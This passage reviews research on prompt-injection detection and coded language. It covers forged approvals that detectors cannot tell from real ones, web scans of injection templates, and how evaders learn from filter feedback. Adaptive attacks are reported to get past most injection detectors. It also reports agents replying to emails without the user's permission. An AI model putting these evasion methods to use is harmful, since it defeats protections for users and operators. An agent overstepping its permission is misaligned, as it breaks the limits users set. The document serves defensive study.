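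Models did better when the researchers told them what a term meant in code. Given a term, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing it, GPT-4 sorted the coded uses from the plain ones. When the researchers kept only answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, 96.2% of the uses GPT-4 marked as coded were correct, but it missed more coded uses. They then ran the method on 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a listed term, and it marked 16,550 uses as coded. In a manual check of 400 of these, 85.3% were correct. Some of the errors were coded uses whose meaning was not in the glossary. For example, the glossary listed "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users aimed the word at liberals.

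### How well newer models recognise coded language

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all from October 2025 or later. Two annotators found coded language of some kind, including respellings, in 44.8% of them. With only a general instruction, the models classified 78.5% to 82.2% of the posts correctly. Adding a description of eleven ways to encode a meaning raised this to between 82.8% and 84.3%.

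GPT-5.4 benefited most. Its recall varied with the kind of encoding:

| Kind of encoding | Examples | Recall, general instruction | Recall, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Sound-alike | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Existing word or sign with a new meaning | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Hint or roundabout description | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Rule-based code, such as numbers for letters | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |

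Existing words with new meanings were the hardest of these in both conditions. Rule-based codes were almost as hard at first but became easy once the prompt mentioned them. No comparable hint exists for a reassigned word, because its form doesn't show that its meaning has changed. The descriptions also caused more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded expressions, they raised its recall from 48.3% to 62.3% but lowered its precision from 79.1% to 70.7%.

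Conventional classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar terms. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two on posts collected with one set of keywords and tested them on posts collected with another. Both classified about 68% of the test posts correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "not coded".

The language of the text also matters. On 800 Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, accuracy with the general instruction was 71.9% for Sonnet 4.6 but only 58.3% for GPT-5.4 and 54.9% for DeepSeek V4. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), named after a code in Chinese reviews, compared several slightly older models and found that none was best on all three of precision, recall and F1.

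### Why a private code suits an injection badly

An attacker could try to write an injection in coded terms, but the agent's model has not learned attackers' conventions by talking with them. It can interpret a coded term only if the term was in its training data, the context makes the meaning clear, or the text explains it.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* tested how language models handle code words they don't know. The study took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and replaced the most important words with code words, one at a time. The models then had to restore the original words and, in a separate test, judge whether each sentence contained misinformation. With a single unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original in only 40% of cases. By the study's fitted curves, understanding fell below half at 0.85 code words per sentence and detection at 2.7, so the model lost the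 meaning well before it stopped flagging the sentence. The test was small and the model is old. A stronger model would work out more from context, but a sufficiently capable detector could use the same context.

Coded terms that a model knows from training are no longer private, because a detector's developers can learn them too. Attackers also need coded terms less than platform users do. Platforms block words for a subject, such as a drug, so users need another way to name it. Attackers usually want the model to take an action, such as sending or forwarding something, which they can request in ordinary words.

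An injection could instead define its own terms, but a detector could then find the definition in the text. Contracts and technical manuals also define terms, so a definition alone is weak evidence of an attack, though it would be more suspicious in a product review or calendar entry.

An agent with long-term memory might read the definition of a coded term in one document and an instruction that uses it in another, weeks later. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) warn in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that someone who shapes an agent's early interactions may influence what it later accepts. They are concerned with permissions, but an attacker could introduce a private vocabulary in the same way. Private codes are unlikely to become common in injections, because the attacker would have to get two texts past the detector and the agent would have to connect them. Operators still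 have a reason to screen what enters an agent's memory.

### Instructions that are harmful only in context

The closest counterpart to a dog whistle in prompt injection is an instruction that looks like an ordinary note or policy. Everyone understands the words, but an outsider doesn't know whether the instruction is appropriate to the user's task.

Harmless-looking instructions contain little for a pattern rule to match. Munirathinam ran a set of rules on 8,276 attack prompts from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

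Flagging every instruction would not work either, because agents need some of them. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool, which may reply that the text should use the active voice. That instruction helps with the user's request, but the same sentence would be out of place in reply to a request for a bank balance.

Sometimes the agent can't do its job without letting outside text influence its decision. *ARGUS* (2026) calls such a task context-dependent and writes the correct next action as

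aₜ = π(q, Cₜ)

where q is the user's request, Cₜ is everything relevant the agent has read so far, and π is the rule that leads from them to an action. A context-aware injection changes one of the items in Cₜ that the action properly depends on. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices that the finance department has approved. The agent has to look for notes of approval, so an attacker can plant a false one.

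A detector that receives only the note can't solve this problem in general. If the same note appears in 200 inboxes and only 100 of the users have authorised the payment, the detector gives all 200 copies the same score, so any threshold flags either all of them or none. Recall therefore always equals the false positive rate, and the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Better training can't change this, because the text doesn't show whether the user authorised the payment. Real attacks differ in wording from legitimate notes, and a detector can exploit the difference, but an attacker can copy the wording of legitimate notes.

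Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of attack with 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair differing in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant was already authorized to act, for example under company policy. In the other, it made a neutral request or remark. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of injections. Meta's first Prompt Guard separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2 with an AUC of 0.59.

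These scores show that the detectors don't react to claims of authority. A classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to, but it would then also flag genuine notices of approval, since a true claim and a false one can have the same wording.

### What knowing the task changes

Some recent detectors take the user's request as an input. AlignSentinel, for example, sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text without instructions. It uses the attention values that a language model computes between each token of the tool output and each token of the user's request. A small classifier processes the values for each pair, averages the results and chooses a class.

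Jia and colleagues tested the detector on tool outputs that GPT-4o had written for agents in eight fields, such as coding and shopping. It missed at most 1% of the conflicting instructions in each field and raised almost no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed between 70% and 100% of the conflicting instructions.

The user's request mattered less than that comparison suggests. A classifier by Chen and colleagues, which reads only the text it is checking, missed at most 17% of planted instructions in any field and had false positive rates of 3% or less. Most of those instructions must therefore have been recognisable without the request. The gap between this classifier and AlignSentinel was wider for direct injections, where the higher-priority text is the developer's instructions. Chen's classifier missed up to 72% of these in one field and had a false positive rate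 of up to 25% in another, while AlignSentinel's error rates stayed at about 1% or below.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, developed a detector called CAD that judges one sentence at a time. Let φ be a model that turns text into a list of numbers, q the user's request, s the whole tool output, and s₋ⱼ the output without sentence sⱼ. CAD represents the sentence by two lists side by side:

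φ(sⱼ) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s₋ⱼ)

The first describes the sentence alone, and the second describes how much the sentence changes the combined request and document. A small classifier then decides whether to delete the sentence before the agent reads the rest. This cut the success rate of a standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 59.6% to zero on AgentDojo, and from 50.0% to 3.5% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 65.8% to 57.6% on AgentDojo and from 46.7% to 36.7% on AgentDyn.

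The researchers also ran CAD without the request, which made little difference on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, however, attack success rose from 3.5% to 7.9% and task completion without an attack fell from 36.7% to 28.3%. Keeping the request but removing the surrounding sentences cut completion to 16.7%, because CAD deleted too much harmless text.

The completion figures are noisy, though. A higher threshold makes CAD delete fewer sentences, which should help the agent finish its work. Yet raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered completion on AgentDyn to 23.3%. Removing the request changed completion by less than that unexplained drop, so the change is weak evidence that the request helped.

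The results of Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors are also mixed. Horizon-Labs never receives the user's request, yet it caught more injections than either of the language-model judges that did. It did so on both AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and it caught every injection on τ-bench. Those injections were in product names, where almost any instruction is out of place, so a detector could catch them without being given the task. Benchmarks like these can't measure how much the request would help a detector catch a forged approval.

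Simply adding the request to a detector's input can also increase false positives. When Liu added the request to Sheltron's input, the false positive rate at the default threshold rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on harmless AgentDojo outputs, and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it for such input.

A judge's instructions may also affect what it catches, and Liu's question to the judges emphasised actions. On BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, one judge caught 61–69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant carried out the user's own task, such as by reversing its answer. Liu didn't try other wordings, so part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. The judges also caught no more than 20% of injections that asked for an unrelated task, although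 these should be easy to spot for a judge that is given the user's request.

Even a model that has all the relevant text may exceed what the user allowed. In the email experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave an agent either a request that only allowed it to read and summarise, or one that allowed it to reply. Llama 3.3 70B replied in over 97% of cases when it had permission. Without permission, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, did worse, replying without permission to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The false claims made little difference because both models often overstepped the user's request without them. These are older open models, so the rates may not apply to current leading ones.

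Knowing the user's request also doesn't show whether a claim is true. If the user wants approved invoices paid, a forged approval fits the task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting, including norms about who may send it, who may receive it and under what conditions. They extend the theory to an agent's actions and argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind, because an attacker can always supply a false statement that would justify the action if it were true. A defender who rejects all such statements will also reject true ones.

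Their argument applies when the agent has no evidence beyond the text. An operator can change that by having the agent look up an approval in a system that the sender can't edit. Before the agent changes data or sends anything out, the defence in *ARGUS* examines the request and the material behind the decision, then releases or blocks the action.

Prompt injections that can be recognized only with context the detector lacks are likely to be a lasting problem, and in one respect a harder one than dog whistles are for platforms. Moderators who learn what a dog whistle means can look for it in later posts, but learning how a false approval is worded helps much less because real approvals will keep using the same words.

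## How fast the wording changes

Keyword lists and most detectors rely on previously seen wording, so they become less effective as authors change what they write. Drift is the change in the wording of evasive text over time. It is separate from volume, the amount of such text in circulation. If ten times as many websites copied one old injection, volume would rise without any drift, and a detector that caught the first copy would catch the others.

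To measure how fast wording changes, researchers need dated examples that cover a long period. Such collections are rare, and the most thorough one covers Instagram hashtags about eating disorders.

### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012, Instagram began restricting searches for tags that promoted eating disorders, but users could still post with those tags. Respelling a tag made the post searchable again.

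*#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) measured how users responded to Instagram's moderation, using about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same data and describes how the team collected it. Instagram's API did not return many of the banned tags, so the team started from nine related tags that still worked and expanded the search from there. Among the most popular tags, they found 17 that Instagram had moderated. They used regular expressions to find respellings of these tags and checked the candidates by hand. This gave them 672 variants, an average of about 40 per moderated tag.

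Variants appeared in large numbers only after April 2012. Use of the moderated tags fell by 52% on average, although people could still post them. Variants drew 30% more likes, but on average there were 70% fewer posts with variants than with the original tags.

The 70% figure seems to conflict with the follow-up study, in which 51% of all posts had a variant and no moderated tag. Both can be right if the 70% is an average over tags, which gives small tags as much weight as large ones, while the 51% pools all the posts. Some of the "variants" also weren't evasive. Two of the three most common variants one edit away from a moderated tag were the ordinary words "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders".

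Chancellor and colleagues measured drift by tracking the edit distance between each variant and its original. For three tags, the distance rose with time, with R² values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.34. This means the fitted trend accounts for 20% to 34% of the variation in distance and doesn't account for the other 66% to 80%. R² doesn't measure how fast the distance rose, because a gentle slope can also have a high R².

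### Testing the momentum figure

Chancellor and colleagues also calculated what they called momentum, the mean ratio of successive edit distances. For distances d₁, d₂, …, dₙ it is

M = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ dᵢ₊₁ / dᵢ

with i running from 1 to n − 1. They reported a mean of 1.3, which looks as if each new variant was 30% further from the original than the one before. Growth like that can't have lasted long. Twenty steps of 30% would turn a distance of one edit into 190, but 632 of the 672 variants were within four edits of the original.

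The formula can produce a mean ratio above 1 even when the distances are not growing. If the distances are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, the ratios between successive distances are 2, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, although the series ends where it began and a straight line fitted to it is flat. This happens because a doubling gives a ratio 1 above the neutral value of 1, while the halving that cancels it gives a ratio only 0.5 below.

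The same bias affects any series that fluctuates. The ratios multiply to dₙ/d₁, so if a series returns to its starting value, their product and geometric mean are both 1. The arithmetic mean, M, is larger than the geometric mean whenever the ratios differ, so M is above 1 for any such series whose distances change. A momentum of 1.3 is weak evidence that the respellings were accelerating. The upward trends for the three tags are better evidence, and they suggest a moderate, irregular rise.

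### Which variants spread, and who used them

Stewart and colleagues sorted the variants by edit distance and counted the posts that contained each kind:

| Edits from the original tag | Distinct variants | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

A larger edit distance doesn't always make a tag harder to recognize. The most common variants at three and four edits included almost intact tags to which users had added "123", an underscore or extra copies of the last letter. Readers recognize these at once, and a keyword entry that matches the beginning of a word would catch many of them.

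Stewart and colleagues also estimated how the odds of using a variant changed each week, after allowing for how long the author had been posting. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Their weekly estimates imply that the odds of a post containing any variant rose by about 32% a year. The odds rose six- to eightfold a year for variants at four edits, depending on the model, and fell slightly for variants at one edit. The wording drifted over months and years, and a small number of heavily altered tags account for much of the change.

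Individual members became less likely to use variant spellings the longer they stayed, and many went back to standard ones. The community as a whole moved further from standard spelling because each wave of newcomers used more variants, and more heavily altered ones, than the wave before. The researchers raise the possibility that some of these newcomers were banned members returning with new accounts, but they had no data to test it.

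The follow-up also casts doubt on the 30% advantage in likes. Among posts by the same member, using a variant made no significant difference to likes, and greater edit distance was associated with only a slight increase. Part of the original gap may come from differences between members who used variants and those who didn't.

The best evidence that moderation caused the drift is a comparison with Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets with a tag moderated on Instagram or a variant of one, 15.0% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. Only 23 of the tweets had a variant more than one edit away from the original tag. The share of posts with variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram after April 2012 but did not change significantly on Twitter. The two sites had somewhat different users, and the Twitter sample is small, but it is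 hard to think of another reason why respellings would multiply only on Instagram.

### Ten hours on Weibo

Wording can change much faster when a platform deletes posts about a subject in the news. Chen, Zhang and Wilson, in *Tweeting Under Pressure* (2013), followed 280,250 users of the Chinese social network Weibo for 44 days in spring 2013. They saved posts, later checked which ones had disappeared, and used Weibo's error messages to tell whether the platform had censored a post or the author had deleted it. Of 37 trending topics, 11 contained newly invented substitutes for names or phrases.

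One of these topics concerned an incident between President Xi Jinping and a Beijing taxi driver. Many users replaced the driver's name with the phrase "Beijing taxi driver", which only people who knew the story would understand. At first the name and the phrase were equally common. Ten hours after Weibo began censoring posts with the original words, use of the phrase jumped and use of the original words declined. The researchers stress that this is a single example and that an outside event could have caused the jump.

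Deletion may also have exaggerated the change. Weibo was more likely to delete posts with the original words before the software saved them, which would make the substitute look more dominant than it was. The researchers reply that most of their data are comments, which Weibo did not censor. But comments disappeared along with the post they belonged to, and the software collected them only overnight, so it would have missed the comments on any post that Weibo removed earlier in the day.

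In the two most heavily censored topics, the substitutes were already in use when the topics began to trend, so users could switch to an existing term once the censorship started. In another topic, about a disputed death, the substitutes appeared only after the first day, when the censorship had already ended. As on Instagram, few people changed their wording, and only about 9% of users wrote both the original words and a substitute. Most people chose one form when they joined the discussion and kept to it. In heavily censored topics, those who joined later mostly chose the substitute.

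### A few templates on many web pages

Prompt injections on public websites look far more uniform. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 of them, including 12,075 in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The Common Crawl search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a server name, roughly a website). The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts, about one in every 87,000 hosts searched.

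To see how much the wording varied, the researchers grouped the injections into templates, which are recurring wordings in which only small parts differ. They removed capitals and punctuation, replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, and grouped injections if the overlap between their main words exceeded 0.75. This reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates. Of these, 54 covered 95% of the injections, and 144 occurred only once.

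The six largest of the ten templates found on the most pages account for 61% of all the injections:

| What the template demands | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| A story about a given subject | 1,463 | 2 |
| Sending the user to another site | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stopping with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Repeating a fixed string without end | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| An editorial about a given subject | 998 | 12 |

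The host counts show that much of this repetition comes from a few site operators who put the same text on hundreds or thousands of pages, so it isn't evidence that thousands of authors independently chose the same wording.

The template for repeating a string appeared on 1,018 hosts, and 1,017 hosts sent injections in a custom field named X-LLM in the HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. The close match suggests that most of these hosts got the text from one source, such as a shared server configuration. Counting every injection separately makes the wording across the web look more settled than counting independent authors would.

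The grouping also hides small changes. If an author replaces one word in a long injection, the overlap stays above 0.75 and the new version joins the old template's group. That is reasonable for finding families of injections, but a study of drift would need to record those changes, since a pattern rule may depend on the replaced word.

### Why looking backwards doesn't measure survival

Khodayari and colleagues checked how long injections had been in place by looking up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. They looked for copies from 3, 6 and 12 months before October 2025:

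| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The figures show that many injections are old, but they aren't survival rates, so they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that prompt injection is highly durable. To calculate a survival rate, you would start with the injections that existed a year ago and count how many remain. This search started with pages that had an injection in October 2025, so it left out every page whose owner had removed one before then.

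Let N₀ be the number of pages that had an injection a year earlier, S the share of those that still have one, and N₁ the number that have one now. If pages don't lose an injection and regain it in between, the backward share is

B = S × N₀ / N₁

B equals S only if the total number of pages with injections has stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 pages had injections in October 2024, 900 owners removed theirs, and 52 new pages acquired one. The search in October 2025 would find 152 pages, and 100 of them (65.8%) would have had an injection a year earlier. The backward share would match the published figure, although only 10% of the original injections had survived.

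The backward share puts an upper limit on growth. S can't be more than 1, so N₀ must be at least 65.8% of N₁. Among pages with archived copies, the number with a detectable injection therefore grew by at most about 52% in the year to October 2025, and by at most about 7% in the last three months of that year.

In January 2026 the same researchers loaded the live pages to find out whether people could see the injections. Of 4,608 injections that had been in the pages' HTML elements, 1,583 (34%) were gone. The researchers mention deactivated listings, changed forms and removed content. Some sites might also have shown automated browsers a different page, so they reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

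About a third of these injections were gone within roughly three months, a much higher turnover than the backward figures suggest. But the two results cover different sets of injections. The forward check left out injections in HTTP headers, which an operator can set once for a whole site and then forget. It included job advertisements and other listings, which disappear when they expire, whether or not anyone wanted the injection removed.

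Neither result measures changes in wording. For the archived copies, the researchers used the same search as before, so a page counted as unchanged if it had any of the listed phrases, even if its owner had switched from one to another. In January they looked for the text they had originally matched, so a thoroughly rewritten injection would count as gone.

### What a search for known phrases can't find

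The scan could find only injections containing one of its 3,963 phrases, which is its most serious limitation for studying drift. The researchers collected phrases from earlier studies, industry reports and published demonstrations, then generated more by swapping in alternative verbs, objects and identities. The resulting list covers many small changes to familiar sentences, but the scan would miss an author who stopped using such sentences altogether.

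Let V(t) be the number of injections on the web at time t, and k(t) the share that contain a listed phrase. If the search has no other errors, it finds

F(t) = k(t) × V(t)

When injection authors switch to wording that isn't on the list, k falls and the search finds fewer injections. The ones it still finds look the same as before and fit into a few templates, so the change in wording would look like a fall in volume.

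This selection effect also affects the study's finding that 99% of the injections openly tried to override the model's task. The search list consisted largely of phrases that do this, so subtler injections had little chance of matching. The forged approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, for example, contain no such phrase. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling their count a lower bound and saying the search may miss implicit, disguised, non-English and previously unseen injections. Their advice to start by targeting the common templates is sensible for a first filter that takes little compute, but their "95% of cases" includes only cases that their phrases could find.

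The scan would also have missed pages that show an injection only to particular AI agents and serve harmless text to everyone else. An attacker could hide from researchers this way without rewording anything.

### A rise in volume

Google repeated its own scan on several editions of Common Crawl and published the results in an April 2026 post. It reported that the malicious category, which included attempts to steal data or delete files, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post doesn't give the underlying counts, so readers can't tell how much of the rise could be chance.

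The 32% increase is a change in volume. It measures growth in F, because Google's method also began with a search for popular phrases. The total may have grown at a different rate. If the share of malicious injections with a known phrase fell from 60% to 50% over those months, the total grew by 58%, because 1.32 × 60/50 is about 1.58. If that share rose from 50% to 60%, perhaps because newcomers were copying well-known examples, the total grew by only 10%.

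The 32% rise in three months that Google reported is compatible with the limit of about 7% for the three months before October 2025, because Google's figure covers only malicious injections, over a later period. The 7% limit applies to all injections with a known phrase, most of which site operators had placed for other purposes.

In their scan of the open web, Google's researchers saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. People writing prompt injections on the open web were apparently slow to adopt better wording, even when it was freely available. However, the scan left out most social media, and Google warns that it might miss uncommon phrasings, so the published attacks may have been in use undetected.

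### A year of pages read by a browser agent

Newer data depends less on a fixed list. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. A language model trained or instructed to recognise injections had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns. Three leading models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if the models found an instruction meant to divert an agent in at least four of the six judgements. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the deduplicated candidates.

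The classifier could flag injections that lacked a familiar phrase. The researchers had to add three attack types to their list because these appeared so often on real sites: fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override the user's preferences. A search for orders to ignore earlier instructions could easily miss all three.

Chen and colleagues label each injection in the collection by its type, place on the page and goal. Across 30,552 distinct injections, the number of combinations of these labels grew from 481 to 614 during 2026, with 42 new ones in the first quarter, 72 in the second and 19 in the third. The share of injections meant to change the model's role rose from 21.4% to 34.8%.

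These figures are the best evidence so far that injections in everyday use are changing, but they describe the mix of attack types, and an author can reword an injection completely without changing its type, place or goal. New combinations would also keep appearing as the sample grows even if attackers did nothing new, because rare ones take longer to find. The increase in role changes is harder to explain by sample growth, but it could still come from a few large sites or from users sending the agent to different parts of the web.

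### What carries over to detectors

Nobody has yet observed the wording of injections on the open web changing quickly. This is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the two large web scans would mostly have missed such changes, and the browser agent's data has so far shown shifts between types of attack rather than fast changes in wording. The age of the common templates is therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a detector will stay effective.

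There is still good reason to think that much of the wording really is stable. Respellings multiplied on Instagram after it moderated the tags, but hardly changed on Twitter, which did not moderate them. Most of the website owners in Khodayari's data are more like the Twitter users. They want to disrupt or identify automated visitors and may not know whether a detector ever stopped their text, so they have little reason to rewrite it. Attackers who target a particular company's agent have more reason to do so, but they can send their injections by email or put them in shared documents, which Common Crawl does not collect.

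If detectors start to put pressure on authors, the rates from the platforms will be a poor guide to how fast the wording of injections changes. An injection's author can replace the whole text at once, without waiting for an audience to learn new terms. Software can also do the rewriting. When Chen and colleagues had a program revise injections from their collection in response to an agent's behaviour, the average success rate across the tested agents reached 78.79%. Without revision, the same injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks.

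Researchers could test for drift directly. They would need a dated sample of injections chosen without a phrase list, with only one example of each wording per host so that a large site doesn't dominate. They could then compare the average difference in wording between injections from different quarters with the average difference within a quarter:

Δ = D(between quarters) − D(within a quarter)

If the wording isn't drifting, Δ should be close to zero, however many injections there are. Comparing each type of attack separately would keep a change in the mix of attacks from looking like a change in wording. The browser-agent collection has the original text and date of each injection, so it could support this test, although it would still lack any injections that both the classifier and the 25 patterns missed.

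## What evaders learn from the filter's responses

People reword a text to get past a filter only after they learn, or at least suspect, that the filter stopped an earlier version. On platforms, they usually do this by trial and error. Someone posts, sees what happens to the post, guesses which rule caused it, and tests the guess by rewording the next post. The more clearly the platform's response indicates the rule, the sooner they find wording that works.

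### From visible bans to silence

A visible ban gives evaders the clearest signal. After Instagram restricted searches for eating disorder tags, anyone could look up a tag or a respelling of it and see within seconds, at no risk, whether it was restricted.

A removal notice comes later, and by then the author has lost the post. It may give only a broad category, such as dangerous acts or adult nudity, so the author has to work out which word or image caused the removal.

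Lower reach is much harder to interpret because view counts vary so much anyway. Suppose a platform halves the views of every video with a certain word, and the natural logarithm of a creator's view counts has a standard deviation of 1. (A video one standard deviation above average then gets 2.7 times the typical number of views.) Halving the views lowers the logarithm by 0.69. If the creator compares *n* videos with the word to *n* videos without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For the expected difference to be twice its standard error,

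0.69 = 2√(2/n), so n ≈ 17

The creator would need about 17 videos of each kind, alike in every other way, to have a fair chance of noticing that the platform had halved the views.

Hardly anyone runs that test. Creators are more likely to change a word after one disappointing video. A more ordinary result usually follows an unusually bad one, whatever the creator changes, so the next video will probably do better and the creator will credit the new spelling. A creator who then gives up the original word also stops collecting evidence that it was allowed.

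When a filter hides a comment without notifying the person who wrote it, as Instagram's Hidden Words does, that person learns nothing from the filter and has no reason to reword the comment unless something else makes them suspect filtering.

### Rules that may not exist

For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators from the US, the UK and Canada in summer 2022. They found the creators by searching TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms, so the interviews show how users of algospeak reason but not how common algospeak is.

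Most of the creators had received at least one violation notice. TikTok had removed videos, temporarily blocked uploads or banned accounts, always over material the researchers describe as benign. The creators used these experiences to predict what else TikTok might penalize. A sex educator used a peach emoji to avoid another nudity violation, and someone who made videos about books avoided writing "murder" when discussing fictional murders.

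Five creators believed TikTok had "shadowbanned" them, meaning it had secretly shown their videos to fewer people. One of them thought TikTok must have taken a word about race as derogatory, and tried an algospeak version of it. Three others were sceptical and thought creators who got fewer views than they expected might wrongly blame the platform. One of these three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

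The researchers couldn't tell from the interviews who was right, because they had no access to TikTok's decisions. Zhao's study of Chinese captions somewhat supports the sceptics, since commercial checking tools flagged only about a third of the words that creators had altered.

Creators also acted on guesses about what the software could read. Seven doubted that respelling still worked and switched to newer disguises, including emojis and gestures, which they thought TikTok would find harder to moderate. Wording can therefore change even if the filter never blocks the old version. Several creators resented the effort, and one complained of spending more time dodging the "little community guidelines bot" than making useful videos.

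### What the author of an injection can see

Someone who plants an injection may get anything from no response at all to unlimited private tests:

| What the author sees | What the author can learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing about this attempt |
| Whether the agent acted | Whether the injection worked, but not why it failed |
| A block message | That the detector stopped the text |
| A risk score | How close the text came to passing |
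| The detector itself, as a download | The score of any text, without anyone noticing |

An attacker who sees only whether the agent acted cannot tell why an injection failed. The detector may have blocked the text, the agent's model may have ignored it, or the agent may never have read it. Each failure needs a different correction, so a block message saves the attacker a lot of guesswork.

A yes-or-no result also carries little information when success is rare. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the information in the result, measured in bits, averages

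H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-block result gives an evader an average of 1 bit of information when an attempt has a 50% chance of passing, but only 0.08 bits when the chance is 1%, because almost every attempt then fails as expected. These failures all look the same unless the filter also returns a score, which lets the evader see which failed version came closer to passing.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) found that such detail helped more against a robust model than against an easy target. It trained a program to write injections, giving it both the basic results and another model's comparisons of its attempts. Removing the comparisons lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points against GPT-4.1-nano, the easy target, and by 11.6 points against the more robust GPT-5-nano, where successes were rare.

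*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew which defence they faced. After each attempt, the website showed them whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the defence had missed it, and whether the assistant had called the email tool with the right recipient and content. They did not see the assistant's reply or a score.

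Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase succeeded. Teams that eventually got past a text classifier had made an average of 89 attempts beforehand, compared with 159 for TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activations after it reads outside text, and 506 for a language model acting as judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and the number of attempts varied widely, with standard deviations of 426, 519 and 948 respectively. Some participants also submitted emails that may not have been attacks, to see how a defence reacted.

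The flags also show how hard it was to evade the defence and still get the assistant to call the email tool. The assistant called the tool about 19% of the time when the defence detected the email, but only 4% of the time when it didn't. Harmless test emails account for part of the gap. The rest suggests that making an email less conspicuous often made it less effective.

In a second phase with stronger defences, nobody got past all of them at once when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. But with the contest's settings, stacked defences also flagged 10% of a sample of ordinary business emails.

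### Adaptive attacks on detectors

An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to how a defence behaves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of defences against such attackers. It covered 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Four were prompt injection detectors. An automated search made up to 800 attempts per scenario against these detectors and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

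The results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro were as follows:

| Detector | Success, fixed attack | Success, adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. The detectors slowed the search, but when it succeeded, it usually needed only a few dozen attempts. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

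The choice of agent also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no detector. Adding Prompt Guard did not change that rate, while Model Armor lowered it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%.

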